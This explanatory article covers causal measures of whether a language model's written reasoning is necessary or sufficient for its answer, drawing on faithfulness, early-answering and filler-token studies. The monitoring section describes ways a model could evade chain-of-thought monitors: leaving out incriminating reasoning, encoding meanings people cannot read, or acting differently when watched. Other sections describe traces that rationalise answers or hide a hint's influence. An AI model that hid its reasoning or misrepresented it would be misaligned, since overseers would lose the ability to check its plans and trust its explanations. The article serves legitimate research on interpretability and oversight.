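# Necessity and sufficiency of written reasoning for a language model's answer

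## Written reasoning, interventions on it, and the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

A large language model is a program that continues text. Before answering a question, it often writes out several sentences or pages of working. This working is called a trace, or, in much of the research literature, a chain of thought. Traces became popular because they raise accuracy on problems that take several steps. People now also read them to find out why a model gave its answer and to catch reasoning that its developers would not want. These uses depend on the trace having contributed to the answer in the way it seems to. For example, a trace that adds two long numbers column by column looks like the calculation that produced the sum. If the model would have given the same sum with the columns deleted, the reader has learned less about how the model reached it than it seemed.

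One family of definitions uses two ideas from causal inference, the study of what would happen if conditions were different, to specify when written reasoning plays a part in a model's answer. The reasoning was necessary if the answer would have been different without it, and sufficient if supplying it produces the answer. Pearl (1999), in *Probabilities of causation*, argued that these are independent aspects of causation and defined a probability for each. Pearl was thinking of court cases, where a plaintiff must show that the defendant's action more probably than not caused the damage. Researchers have since applied these probabilities to language models.

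### How an answer can bypass the trace

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, picks one, appends it and starts again. A setting called temperature governs the pick: at temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, and at higher settings it draws at random according to the probabilities. Trace and answer come out as one continuous sequence, which the reader (or a script) then cuts in two, as *CausalFlip* (2026) does when it labels the first part reasoning tokens and the second part answer tokens. *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) gives the probability of the whole as a product:

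P(trace, answer | question) = P(trace | question) × P(answer | question, trace)

The second factor still conditions on the question as well as the trace. Both are in the model's context when it generates the first token of its answer, and nothing in the way it generates text restricts it to the trace.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, draw this as a graph with three nodes: the question (together with any instructions around it), the trace and the answer. Arrows run from question to trace, from trace to answer, and directly from question to answer. Without the direct arrow, the graph is a chain in which the question influences the answer only through the trace. If the arrow from trace to answer is removed instead, the question becomes a common cause of the trace and the answer, which are otherwise unrelated. A model that generates left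 to right can behave in any of these ways, because its architecture allows all three arrows but doesn't determine how much influence each carries. *Correlation or Causation* (2025), which applies the same graphs to GPT-4 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, concludes that every language model has all three arrows to some extent, and that its behaviour is probably a mixture of reasoning and explaining.

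How much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, and how much directly on the prompt, can differ sharply between tasks. Bao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, at temperature zero. On school word problems, it scored 74% with its own traces. Replacing the numbers in those traces with random digits cut accuracy to 2%, but adding a remark that favoured a wrong answer to the instructions, with the traces left intact, did not change accuracy. On long addition, random digits in the trace lowered accuracy only from 78% to 76%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But a remark favouring a wrong sum cut accuracy from 77% to 20%, even when the trace contained a fully correct calculation. These results are weak evidence about current models. They do show that the answer can depend on the trace in one task and be influenced directly by the instructions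 in another, even when the traces look equally careful.

### Faithfulness and post-hoc rationalisation

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects how the model reached its answer, but papers make this precise in different ways. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) requires a faithful trace to meet three conditions: the trace leaves little uncertainty about the answer, it captures whatever in the question bears on the answer, and altering the trace changes the answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) compares the earlier steps on which the model statistically relies with the earlier steps that would logically justify what comes next, and counts a trace as faithful to the extent that the two agree. Under this second definition, a trace can influence the answer and still be unfaithful if it does so through a sentence that the written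 argument does not use.

Most definitions aim to exclude post-hoc rationalisation, in which a trace supports an answer that was already settled and does not depend on the trace. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) call such an answer pre-committed, and they imitated the phenomenon experimentally. They asked small models whether sentences about sport were plausible. In one case, about the footballer Lionel Messi, the model wrote a true premise and answered correctly. They then ran the question again while adding a direction associated with the answer "yes" to the model's internal activations at every token. The answer flipped, and the model wrote in its new trace that Messi is a basketball player. The push towards "yes" came before the false premise that justified it, although the trace alone reads like an ordinary argument with a factual mistake.

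Even in this example, the answer may have depended on the trace, because the false sentence that Messi plays basketball may have helped to produce the "yes". Cox and colleagues also observed a clearer pattern, in which the model writes true premises and then a conclusion that does not follow from them. In those cases, the text can hardly have produced the answer. The definition of post-hoc rationalisation thus requires both that the answer was settled early and that it does not depend on the text, and evidence for the first does not establish the second. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) studies the timing by examining a model's activations before the first token of the trace and after the last, but testing for dependence requires an experiment on the text.

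### Setting the trace by hand

Intervening on a variable, written do(...), means setting its value regardless of what it would otherwise have been. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (Galhotra and Halpern, 2024) follows the formal treatment in which a causal model consists of one equation for each variable, and an intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. To intervene on a trace, the experimenter writes or pastes text where the language model would have written its own, lets the model continue from there, and records the answer. This removes the arrow from question to trace, because the question no longer affects what the trace contains. The arrows from trace to answer and from question to answer remain.

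Comparing ordinary transcripts with and without a trace can mislead, because a model may write long traces mainly for hard questions. Answers with long traces will then be wrong more often, even if every trace helps. An intervention removes the link between difficulty and traces because the experimenter decides which questions get a trace.

"Without the trace" also needs a definition. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) allows the alternative to a given trace to be either no trace or an incorrect one. Cox and colleagues tested both on five models and four kinds of question. Replacing the trace with three dots changed the answer in at most a fifth of cases for 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task. Replacing it with a trace that argued for the opposite answer changed far more answers. On questions about whether a historical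 statement contains an anachronism, more than half of the answers flipped in every model. So these models could spot an anachronism without written reasoning, but bad reasoning still often changed their answers. Deleting the trace therefore suggests much less dependence on it than substituting an opposing one. A third option is to tell the model to answer at once, without any working, but this is less clean because the new instruction changes the question node along with the trace.

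### The three probabilities

Let T = 1 mean that the trace is present and T = 0 that it is absent, in whichever sense the experimenter has chosen. Let A be the answer the model gives, and a the particular answer of interest, right or wrong. Write A₁ for the answer the model would give under do(T = 1) and A₀ for the answer it would give under do(T = 0). In the form given by Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, the definitions are then:

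PN = P(A₀ ≠ a | T = 1, A = a)

PS = P(A₁ = a | T = 0, A ≠ a)

PNS = P(A₁ = a, A₀ ≠ a)

The probability of necessity, PN, applies to a run in which the trace was present and the answer was a. It is the chance that the answer would have been different without the trace. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) illustrates PN with a smoker who has cancer and wonders how likely it is that she would be free of it had she never smoked. The probability of sufficiency, PS, applies to a run in which the trace was absent and the answer was not a. It is the chance that adding the trace would have produced a. The corresponding example is a healthy non-smoker who wonders how likely it is that smoking would have given her cancer. The probability of necessity and sufficiency, PNS, is the share of all cases, whatever the actual trace and answer, in which the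 answer would be a with the trace and something else without it.

PN and PS can differ substantially, as an arithmetic example in *Does Reasoning Emerge?* (González and Nori, 2024) shows. The example uses the whole numbers from 1 to 400, with divisibility by 3 as the cause and divisibility by 6 as the effect. PN is 1 because every number divisible by 6 would lose that property if it were not divisible by 3. PS is 0.50 because about half of the numbers not divisible by 3 are even, and only those would become divisible by 6 if they were made divisible by 3. The cause here is a fact within a problem, since González and Nori were testing whether language models reason correctly about such facts. They do not apply the two probabilities to the model's own trace. Yu and colleagues take that further step by treating the trace as the cause.

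### One hundred cases

Suppose a model faces 100 questions, and for each one we somehow know what it would answer with its trace and without it. For each question, a stands for some fixed answer. The cases divide as follows.

| Kind of case | With the trace | Without the trace | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| a either way | a | a | 40 |
| a only with the trace | a | not a | 35 |
| a only without the trace | not a | a | 5 |
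| never a | not a | not a | 20 |

The model answers *a* in 40 + 35 = 75 cases with the trace, a rate of 0.75, and in 40 + 5 = 45 cases without it, a rate of 0.45.

In the table, the model answers a with the trace but not without it in 35 of the 100 cases, so PNS = 0.35. The model answers a with the trace in 75 cases, and in 35 of those it would have answered differently without the trace, so PN = 35/75 = 0.47. Without the trace, the model does not answer a in 55 cases (35 + 20), and adding the trace would produce a in 35 of those, so PS = 35/55 = 0.64.

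An experimenter who ran the comparison would most naturally report the difference in rates, 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30, which equals none of the three probabilities. This difference comes from subtracting the 5 cases that the trace turns away from a from the 35 that it turns to a, so it doesn't show that the trace made a difference to 40 questions. The three probabilities count only the 35 cases in their numerators, and they differ because they divide by different totals. The effect of these totals is clearest for another 40 cases, in which the model answers a with or without the trace. These cases lower PN because the trace was present and made no difference, but they don't affect PS, which concerns only cases in which the model fails to answer a on its own.

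The figures for PN and PS assume exogeneity, which means that whether the trace is present is independent of how the answer would respond to it. Tossing a coin for each question to decide whether the model gets its trace would satisfy this assumption, apart from chance imbalances. Tian and Pearl show that, under the full form of the assumption, PN is PNS divided by the rate of a with the trace, and PS is PNS divided by the rate of other answers without it. Here, this again gives 0.35/0.75 for PN and 0.35/0.55 for PS.

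Now suppose the model decides when to write a trace, and writes one for only 10 of the 40 questions that it answers with a either way, but for four fifths of each of the other three kinds (28, 4 and 16 questions). Of the 58 answers with a trace, 38 are a, and of the 42 without, 31 are a. The rates are 0.66 with the trace and 0.74 without, so written reasoning looks harmful, even though the table has not changed and the trace would still raise the rate of a by 0.30 if the experimenter controlled it. PNS is still 0.35. PN has risen to 28/38, or 0.74, because the model now answers most of the easy questions, which previously lowered PN, without a trace.

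"Necessity" and "sufficiency" are also used for simpler quantities. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) uses "sufficiency" for the rate of the effect given the cause, which would be 0.75 here, and "necessity" for one minus the rate without the cause, which would be 0.55. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) defines the probability of necessity as the share of cases with the outcome in which the factor was present. If half of all runs had a trace, that would be 75 out of 120, or 0.63. The same table therefore gives a "necessity" of 0.47, 0.55 or 0.63, depending on the definition. For Jia and colleagues, "sufficiency" means that a reader who sees only the trace could predict the answer.

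### What one run can and cannot reveal

An ordinary experiment can't provide all the information in the table, because each case is run either with the trace or without it, and the experimenter sees only one answer. If the model had its trace and answered a, the case could be one of the 40 or one of the 35, and the transcript doesn't show which. If it had no trace and answered a, the case could be one of the 40 or one of the 5. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. *The Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference* credits the point to Paul Holland's 1986 work and explains that nobody can give a patient a treatment, watch what happens, then rewind to the moment before and withhold it.

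Running more cases does not determine PNS or PN, because other tables fit the same rates. For example, the model could answer a with or without the trace in 30 cases, only with the trace in 45, only without it in 15, and never in 10. The rates are again 0.75 and 0.45, with a difference of 0.30, but PNS is now 0.45 and PN is 0.60. The two rates only confine PNS to a range unless the experimenter adds an assumption about how traces can act.

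A language model at temperature zero is an unusual experimental subject because the experimenter can ask it a question with the trace, clear everything, ask again without the trace, and see both answers. Repeating either run gives the same result, apart from small numerical irregularities in the hardware. The experimenter can therefore assign each case to one of the four kinds, fill in the table by counting, and determine whether the answer to a single question would have been different. The experimenter still has to choose what text, if any, replaces the missing trace.

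Many experiments sample at temperatures above zero, where the same question and trace may yield a on one run and another answer on the next, so a case need not belong to any one kind. Cox and colleagues sampled at 0.7. Watson and Beckers analyse systems like this, in which chance remains even after every cause has its value. If no hidden factor ties the run with the trace to the run without it, the answer the model would have given without the trace is a fresh draw, independent of the one observed. PN is then the rate of answers other than a without the trace, PS is the rate of a with it, and PNS is the product of the two. For one question with sampled rates of 0.75 with the trace and 0.45 without it, PN is 0.55, PS is 0.75 and PNS is 0.41. All three are higher than in the table, although the two rates are the same. The variation in the table was between questions that each responded in a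 fixed way, while here it is within a single question. An average over many questions at a positive temperature contains both kinds of variation, so a reported PN is hard to interpret without knowing what its author held fixed.

### The question

Pearl held that an explanation of a particular event should appeal to both necessity and sufficiency. It is a separate question whether a faithful trace must be necessary for the answer (the answer would have been different without it), sufficient to produce it, or both. Unlike a cause of disease, a trace is also supposed to describe how the answer came about, and that description can be wrong. The choice of requirement matters mainly for the 40 cases in which the model answers a with or without the trace. If faithfulness requires necessity, the trace is unfaithful in all of them, even where the model worked through the text but had another way to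 reach the same answer. One form of this is overdetermination, where two causes are present and each is enough by itself. If sufficiency is the only requirement, the trace can count as faithful in all 40 cases, including any in which the model ignored what it had written.

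## The view that the answer must depend on the reasoning

Anyone who offers a reasoning trace as an explanation claims that its steps led the model to the answer. An experimenter can test this claim by deleting the trace, cutting it short or reversing its assertions. If the model still gives the same answer, it could reach that answer without the original steps. People who require necessity then conclude that those steps did not lead the model to the answer, however sensible they seem.

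People who hold this view have a practical worry. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the written reasoning lists no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believe that reasoning will look for the fault in the wrong place. Barez and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers that use written reasoning, and it judged that 21.7% of them based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the written reasoning describes the model's computation. Among 35 papers on medical AI, the share was 40%.

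Three definitions of faithfulness all require the answer to depend on the written reasoning, but they differ on what else is required. *LIFT* (2025) requires only that the answer causally depend on the steps of the reasoning trace. *RFEval* (2026) also requires the reasoning and the answer to keep to one consistent position. Barez and colleagues list four conditions: the steps must be relevant, the conclusion must depend on them, the trace must disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning should be sound. They relax the last condition because a model can itself reason badly.

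### The negation criterion

Barez and colleagues consider an assertion irrelevant, and exclude it from the explanation, if replacing it with its logical negation leaves the answer unchanged. Their running example asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The fifth step of the trace gives the hypotenuse as 13 cm, and the sixth adds the three sides to get 30 cm. If an experimenter changes the fifth step to say that the hypotenuse is not 13 cm and the model still answers 30 cm, the model must have obtained the 13 from somewhere else.

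*Project Ariadne* (2026) writes this kind of edit as an intervention, do(sₖ = s′ₖ), where sₖ is the k-th step and s′ₖ is a text that contradicts it. The model then regenerates all later steps. If the experimenter changed the fifth step but kept the original sixth, the model could get 30 cm from the sixth, and the fifth would look irrelevant even if the model had needed it to write the sixth.

Contradicting a step disrupts the model's answer more than deleting it, as Cox and colleagues found for whole traces, so if the answer stays the same even after a step is negated, that is stronger evidence of irrelevance than deletion alone could give. If the answer does change, the model may have followed the false sentence even though it would have reached 30 cm with no sentence there. The criterion is therefore better at detecting irrelevant steps than at proving that a step was necessary. It can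 also misclassify a step as irrelevant when the model used it but had a second way to reach the answer, which is the problem of redundant causes.

Some idle steps are harmless. The trace in the example opens with a statement that the task is to find the perimeter, and a model would probably answer 30 cm even if that statement were changed. The criterion matters most for steps that appear to supply something the answer needs.

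### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, introduced a set of tests that researchers still adapt in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they sampled 100 reasoning traces, which averaged four sentences, and then asked for the single most likely answer. Because they asked for the answer separately, they could put any text before that request.

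The early-answering test cuts the trace after each sentence, starting from an empty trace, and records how often the model gives the same answer as it does with the full trace. The empty trace amounts to a deletion test, and the share of answers that change is PN averaged over whatever answers the model gave. The area above the curve of matching answers summarises the whole series. A value of 0 means that the model gave its final answer from the start every time, and higher values mean that later sentences still changed it.

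Lanham and colleagues had a second model rewrite one sentence of a trace so that it contained a mistake. They then discarded everything after that sentence and let the first model continue. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. In the original trace, the model multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%. After the edit changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

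A trace could help even if the model ignored its content, because each additional token gives the model another round of computation before it must answer. Lanham and colleagues checked for this with the filler test, which replaced the trace with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest trace for the question, and measured accuracy. They also had another model reword the beginning of the trace without seeing the question. If the benefit came from a code hidden in the phrasing, rewording should have removed that benefit.

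The results varied widely between tasks. Four of the eight show the range:

| Task | Early answering (area) | Added mistakes (area) | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

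On AQuA, the written reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time, but on three sets of science questions it did so less than 10% of the time. Replacing the reasoning with dots did not raise accuracy, and rewording it left accuracy about the same on almost every task. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues suspected that a model that can already predict the answer relies less on what it writes. They did not take a passed test as proof of faithfulness, because each test was meant to exclude one kind of failure and they had no independent view of the model's process to check the results against.

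### Later results on longer traces

Those figures come from older models, and developers have since trained models to reason at much greater length. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, applied early answering after every sentence to Qwen3, a family of open reasoning models. With Qwen3-4B, the smallest they tested, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote 760 more tokens on average after the last change. In the other queries, the model had already given its final answer with no trace, so deleting the whole trace would have altered at most about a third of the answers.

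This average combines very different results across tasks. The model almost never changed its answer when selecting a software tool, but it changed about half its answers on multiple-choice questions. The count also depends on whether brief reversals are included. Multiple-choice and numerical answers switched away and back about three times per trace. Datta and colleagues proposed a filter that ignores a switch unless it lasts for several sentences.

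*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that five reasoning models wrote 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. Those later tokens were unnecessary for the answer, but the earlier ones may have been indispensable. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) distinguishes truncation, which tests whether the opening part of a trace is enough, from deleting a single step, which tests whether that step is necessary.

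In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) more directly tested Lanham and colleagues' suspicion about models that already know the answer. They gave four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters the same exam questions in eight languages. The models had seen far less text in some of these languages, and so could recall fewer facts in them. Resck and colleagues measured whether the most probable answer changed, how far the probability of the original answer fell, and how far the natural logarithm of that probability fell. The last two measures can show an effect that the first misses. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the most probable answer stays the same, but the probability drops by 0.30 and its logarithm by 0.41.

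On factual questions, replacing one word of the trace with its opposite shifted the probability of 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. Among questions with valid answers in both languages, the edit changed the chosen option only in Yoruba for 80 questions and only in English for 9. On mathematics and logic, where a model has to work out the answer in any language, the counts were 73 and 40. The evidence has weaknesses. Only 35% of the Yoruba outputs were valid, against 97% in English, and early answering did not show the same rise from English to Yoruba on factual questions. Within a single language, less confident answers did not depend more on the trace.

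Still, the comparison shows that requiring necessity has an awkward consequence. A model could write the same inference in English and in Yoruba, and only the Yoruba trace might pass, because the model has another way to reach the answer in English. Whether a trace is necessary therefore depends on both the trace and whether the model can reach the answer without it. As models learn more, fewer of their traces will pass, even if they write and use them exactly as before.

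### Necessary for the answer or necessary for the task

PN concerns particular answers. In another sense of the word, a trace is necessary if the model cannot do a kind of task at all without writing. Let r₁ be the share of questions that the model answers correctly with a trace, and r₀ the share it answers correctly without one. On at least r₁ − r₀ of the questions, the model must be right with the trace and wrong without it. Dividing by r₁ gives a minimum for the PN of correct answers:

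PN ≥ 1 − r₀/r₁

If r₀ is 0, this minimum is 1, because a model that never succeeds without writing needed the trace for every correct answer it gave. On AQuA, accuracy was 28% without the trace and 43% with it, so PN for correct answers was at least 0.35.

The reverse does not hold, because a trace can be necessary for many individual answers even if the model does the task equally well without it. This may have happened on LogiQA, where the trace raised accuracy by only one percentage point, which gives a minimum PN of 0.02, yet shortening the trace changed answers more often than on any task except AQuA. If the model answered 43 of 100 questions correctly with the trace and 42 without it, but only 22 of these were the same questions, the trace would be necessary for 21 of the 43 correct answers, a PN of 0.49, even though it barely changed overall accuracy.

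Emmons and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, distinguish reasoning as computation, where the model needs the text to work something out, from reasoning as rationalisation, where the text justifies an answer the model could have reached without it. As *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarises their result, on sufficiently difficult tasks the written reasoning becomes a necessary part of the computation, so models have to reveal their reasoning.

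*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect this dependence in transformers, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer processes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A late result can return to an early layer only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it again. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can accommodate must therefore pass through the text, which serves as working memory. The paper adds that humans can by default understand this text, because models learn from human language and tend to use words as people do. This second claim is an observation about present models and does not follow from the architecture.

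### Why oversight may not need faithfulness

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, want to use traces for monitoring. A monitor is an automated system that reads a model's trace and flags signs of misbehaviour. If a model is planning to sabotage a project, the monitor can catch it when only part of the plan appears in the trace, even if the trace omits many other influences on the model's answer and would fail a strict test of faithfulness.

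Monitoring requires some assurance that a harmful plan will leave signs in the text. Models often write out their reasoning when they don't have to, and monitors have caught misbehaviour that way, but Korbak and colleagues regard this propensity as fragile. A penalty on long traces during training could weaken it, and so could a model's awareness that someone is reading. Necessity in the task sense would be harder to remove, because a model that can't plan a complex attack without writing has to write something, whatever its inclination. Korbak and colleagues object that existing faithfulness tests don't separate propensity from necessity and mostly use simple questions, for which the model may not need a trace.

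For this reason, some researchers propose to measure monitorability directly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* calls it a concrete alternative to faithfulness, and offers inexpensive measures of whether a reader can follow a trace and how much of the required reasoning it covers. Barez and colleagues accept that an unfaithful trace can help a monitor if it contains some information about malicious intent, but they object to using the same trace as an explanation. The fact that models must write out their reasoning when planning a cyberattack is little help to a doctor who wants to know why a model recommended a drug.

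Korbak and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the argument for monitoring. A model that must write some of its reasoning may still leave out the incriminating part. It could also give its tokens meanings that people can't decode. And some serious harms may require little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust models with important decisions. The task sense of necessity supports monitoring only where the dangerous action is too hard for the model to plan without text.

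### What models can do without writing

The limit on what models can answer without written reasoning has risen. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) made 13 leading models answer immediately by disabling reasoning and beginning each reply with the word "Answer:", usually after showing the model some solved examples. GPT-5.5 answered 98.5% of four-digit multiplication problems correctly this way.

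That figure also limits PN, because the trace can be necessary for a correct answer only on a question that the model gets wrong without it. PN for correct answers is therefore at most (1 − r₀)/r₁, which is about 0.015 with r₀ at 0.985 and r₁ close to 1. If GPT-5.5 writes out four-digit multiplications digit by digit, the writing can be necessary for only about 15 of every 1,000 correct products, so a necessity test would reject nearly all such working.

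Some models still fail at other tasks without written reasoning. Qwen3.5-397B, which answered about 90% of the multiplications correctly, scored close to zero on problems with five to seven nested arithmetic operations. A long multiplication may look like more work than a short chain of nested sums, so how hard a task looks is a poor guide to whether a model needs written reasoning to solve it.

Filler makes the limit harder to locate. Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from dots in 2023, but *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) credits the researcher Ryan Greenblatt with overturning that result for recent models. When Greenblatt inserted 300 counting tokens before the answer, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that chain three facts rose from 18% to 34%. Baherwani and colleagues measured gains of up to 13 percentage points from using the same text for every question, such as a list of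 animals or numbers. So r₀ depends on what replaces the trace. A claim that a model cannot do a task without reasoning in words should use the highest r₀ obtained so far, though a better filler could always raise it.

The architectural argument still holds after these gains, but it applies to fewer problems. Fixed filler can't carry a result from a late layer back to an early one, because the model doesn't choose the filler's content. Filler can give the model more positions for parallel computation, but it can't lengthen the longest chain of consecutive steps, so a sufficiently long chain must still go through text that the model writes. However, models can learn to fit more of a problem into the layers they have, or recall part of it from memory, and each such gain lets them answer more problems directly from the question.

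Tracking this requires repeated measurement. Redwood Research's *measuring no cot math time horizon* estimates how long humans would need for the mathematics problems that a model answering immediately solves half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 estimated the human times, so the absolute lengths are uncertain. The monitoring argument depends on how much a model can do without writing, which this measure addresses and a test of whether one particular answer depended on its trace does not. But success on easy mathematics problems is only weak evidence of whether a model could plan sabotage without writing.

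### What a passed test leaves open

Even where the answer depends on the trace, it may not depend on the reasoning. Deleting the trace removes both the words and the token positions they occupied. If the model fails with no trace but succeeds with meaningless text of equal length, then it needed the positions. In an extreme case, Baherwani and colleagues found that filler improved Qwen3-235B's multiplication even when they prevented the filler positions from drawing on any of the preceding text, including the question. The filler therefore could not have held any calculation about the numbers in the problem.

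Failure with filler also does not prove that the model needed the original words. Filler made of animal or fruit names cut Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication from about 90% to nearly zero, largely because the model stopped using the short answer format and wrote long outputs. Barez and colleagues raise the same problem for edited traces in general. An edited trace may be text that the model would never have produced, and the model's answer may change because the text is strange, even if the missing step contributed nothing.

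The format of a solution can also make an answer look dependent on the reasoning. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave small open models finished solutions to school word problems, with errors introduced into the last third of each. The errors lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed the sentence stating the answer but kept all the working, errors in the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points. In another test, the working was correct but the final line gave a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line in 63% to 100% of cases, Phi-4 with 14 billion in 30%, and Qwen 2.5-32B in 1%.

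With the smaller models, a researcher using a corruption test can therefore mistake dependence on a single line for dependence on the reasoning. Early answering tests may have the same problem, since cutting off the end of a trace usually removes the stated answer. Garcia recommends first checking whether the model can answer from the question alone, then noting where the solution states its answer, and finally corrupting every part of the solution. The decline at 32 billion parameters suggests that the effect may be small in the largest models, which Garcia did not test. In the same study, fewer than 5% of answers were settled early while the model was writing. A model may therefore use the text to work out a problem when it writes the solution, but copy the last line when it reads a finished one.

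Even with controls for length, format and unnatural text, an answer can depend on a trace that misrepresents how the model produced it. In the triangle example, Barez and colleagues add the false hint "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" to the question. The model may copy this sum into its last step and answer 32 cm without mentioning the hint. Changing the last step back might well restore 30 cm, which would show that the answer depends on the trace. But the step looks like an addition the model performed, when the model copied it from the hint.

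Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that a hint can change the answer through a trace that never mentions it. They call such a trace incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any trace has to compress a great deal of parallel computation into prose. They report that many traces that failed a test for mentioning hints counted as faithful on other measures, more than half of them in some models. Barez and colleagues consider leaving out a critical cause a failure of faithfulness in itself. On either definition, a necessity test can show that the model used the text, but not why the model wrote it.

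## The view that the reasoning must be enough to produce the answer

Suppose a bank's model declines a loan application. Its trace mentions the applicant's income and debts, and deleting either makes the model approve the loan, so the trace passes a test of necessity. But the model also relied on the applicant's postcode, which appears in the application but not in the trace. Someone who weighed only the written considerations would have approved the loan, so the trace is not enough to produce the model's answer, and it omits the factor an auditor most needs to find.

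People who require sufficiency argue that a reader uses the trace as a substitute for the model's internal computation, so the trace has to contain whatever determined the answer. The same inference can also pass a necessity test in Yoruba and fail it in English, even though a reader learns as much from either trace. A sufficiency requirement avoids this problem because it can pass both.

### Three readings of sufficiency

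"Enough to produce the answer" has at least three meanings. On the informational reading, a reader who sees only the trace can predict the model's answer. The usual measure is the entropy H, which is the uncertainty that remains about the answer once the trace is known:

H(answer | trace) = − Σ P(trace, answer) log₂ P(answer | trace)

The sum runs over all pairs of trace and answer. The entropy is 1 bit if every trace leaves two answers equally likely, 0.47 bits if one answer has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, and 0 if the trace determines the answer. Jia and colleagues adopt this interpretation and use a separate model as the reader.

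The interventional reading is P(a | do(trace)), the chance that the model answers a when an experimenter puts the trace into its context. Pearl's PS is narrower because it leaves out cases where the model would have answered a without the trace. In the 100 cases introduced earlier, P(a | do(trace)) is 0.75 and PS is 0.64.

The two figures happen to be close here. Two other sets of 100 cases show how far apart they can be:

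| Questions | a either way | a only with the trace | a only without it | never a | P(a given do(trace)) | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40 | 35 | 5 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Easy questions | 95 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Misleading traces | 0 | 30 | 60 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

On the easy questions, the model nearly always answers a with the trace, but the trace never helps it reach that answer. In the last row, the trace changes the model's answer from a to something else in 60 cases. PS excludes all 60 because the model answers a without the trace.

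A table of this kind can't settle the informational reading, because it doesn't record what the traces contain. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia, and its trace contains only the remark that this is a geography question that calls for careful recall. The model answers Canberra whenever an experimenter pastes in that trace, so P(a | do(trace)) is 1, but a reader who sees the trace without the question can't name the city. A trace can also give a reader enough information to predict an answer without being enough to make the model produce it. A reader can tell from a correct column addition which sum to expect, but in Bao and colleagues' experiment a remark favouring a wrong sum usually overrode the addition.

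An auditor who has only the transcript needs the informational reading of sufficiency, while the probability of sufficiency (PS) matters to a developer who wants to know whether a trace would make a failing model answer correctly.

### Sufficiency scores for extracted passages

Before models routinely wrote traces, researchers asked a similar question about passages selected from a model's input. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the words or sentences that supported the right answer. They called such a passage a rationale. Their scores for whether a rationale had influenced the model are an early version of the present debate. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted answer on the full input x, and let r be the rationale:

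comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is a deletion test, like the tests for necessity. It measures how much the model's confidence drops when the rationale is removed, so a high score is good. Sufficiency measures how much confidence drops when the model sees only the rationale, so a score near zero is good. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.90 on the full text, 0.85 on the rationale alone and 0.30 on the rest of the text, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05.

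DeYoung and colleagues tested LIME on film reviews. LIME estimates the importance of each word by altering the input and observing how the prediction changes. They averaged the results over selections ranging from 1% to 50% of the words. Removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the probability of the model's original prediction by 0.187, compared with 0.058 for randomly ranked words. Keeping only LIME's highest-ranked words lowered it by 0.093, compared with 0.330 for randomly ranked words. LIME therefore did better than random ranking on both tests.

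The ERASER test of sufficiency is stricter than P(a | do(trace)). A rationale is part of the input, so the experimenter can remove everything else and test the model on the rationale alone. When the experimenter sets a trace by hand, the question normally stays in the context, and the model can use it to work out anything the trace omits.

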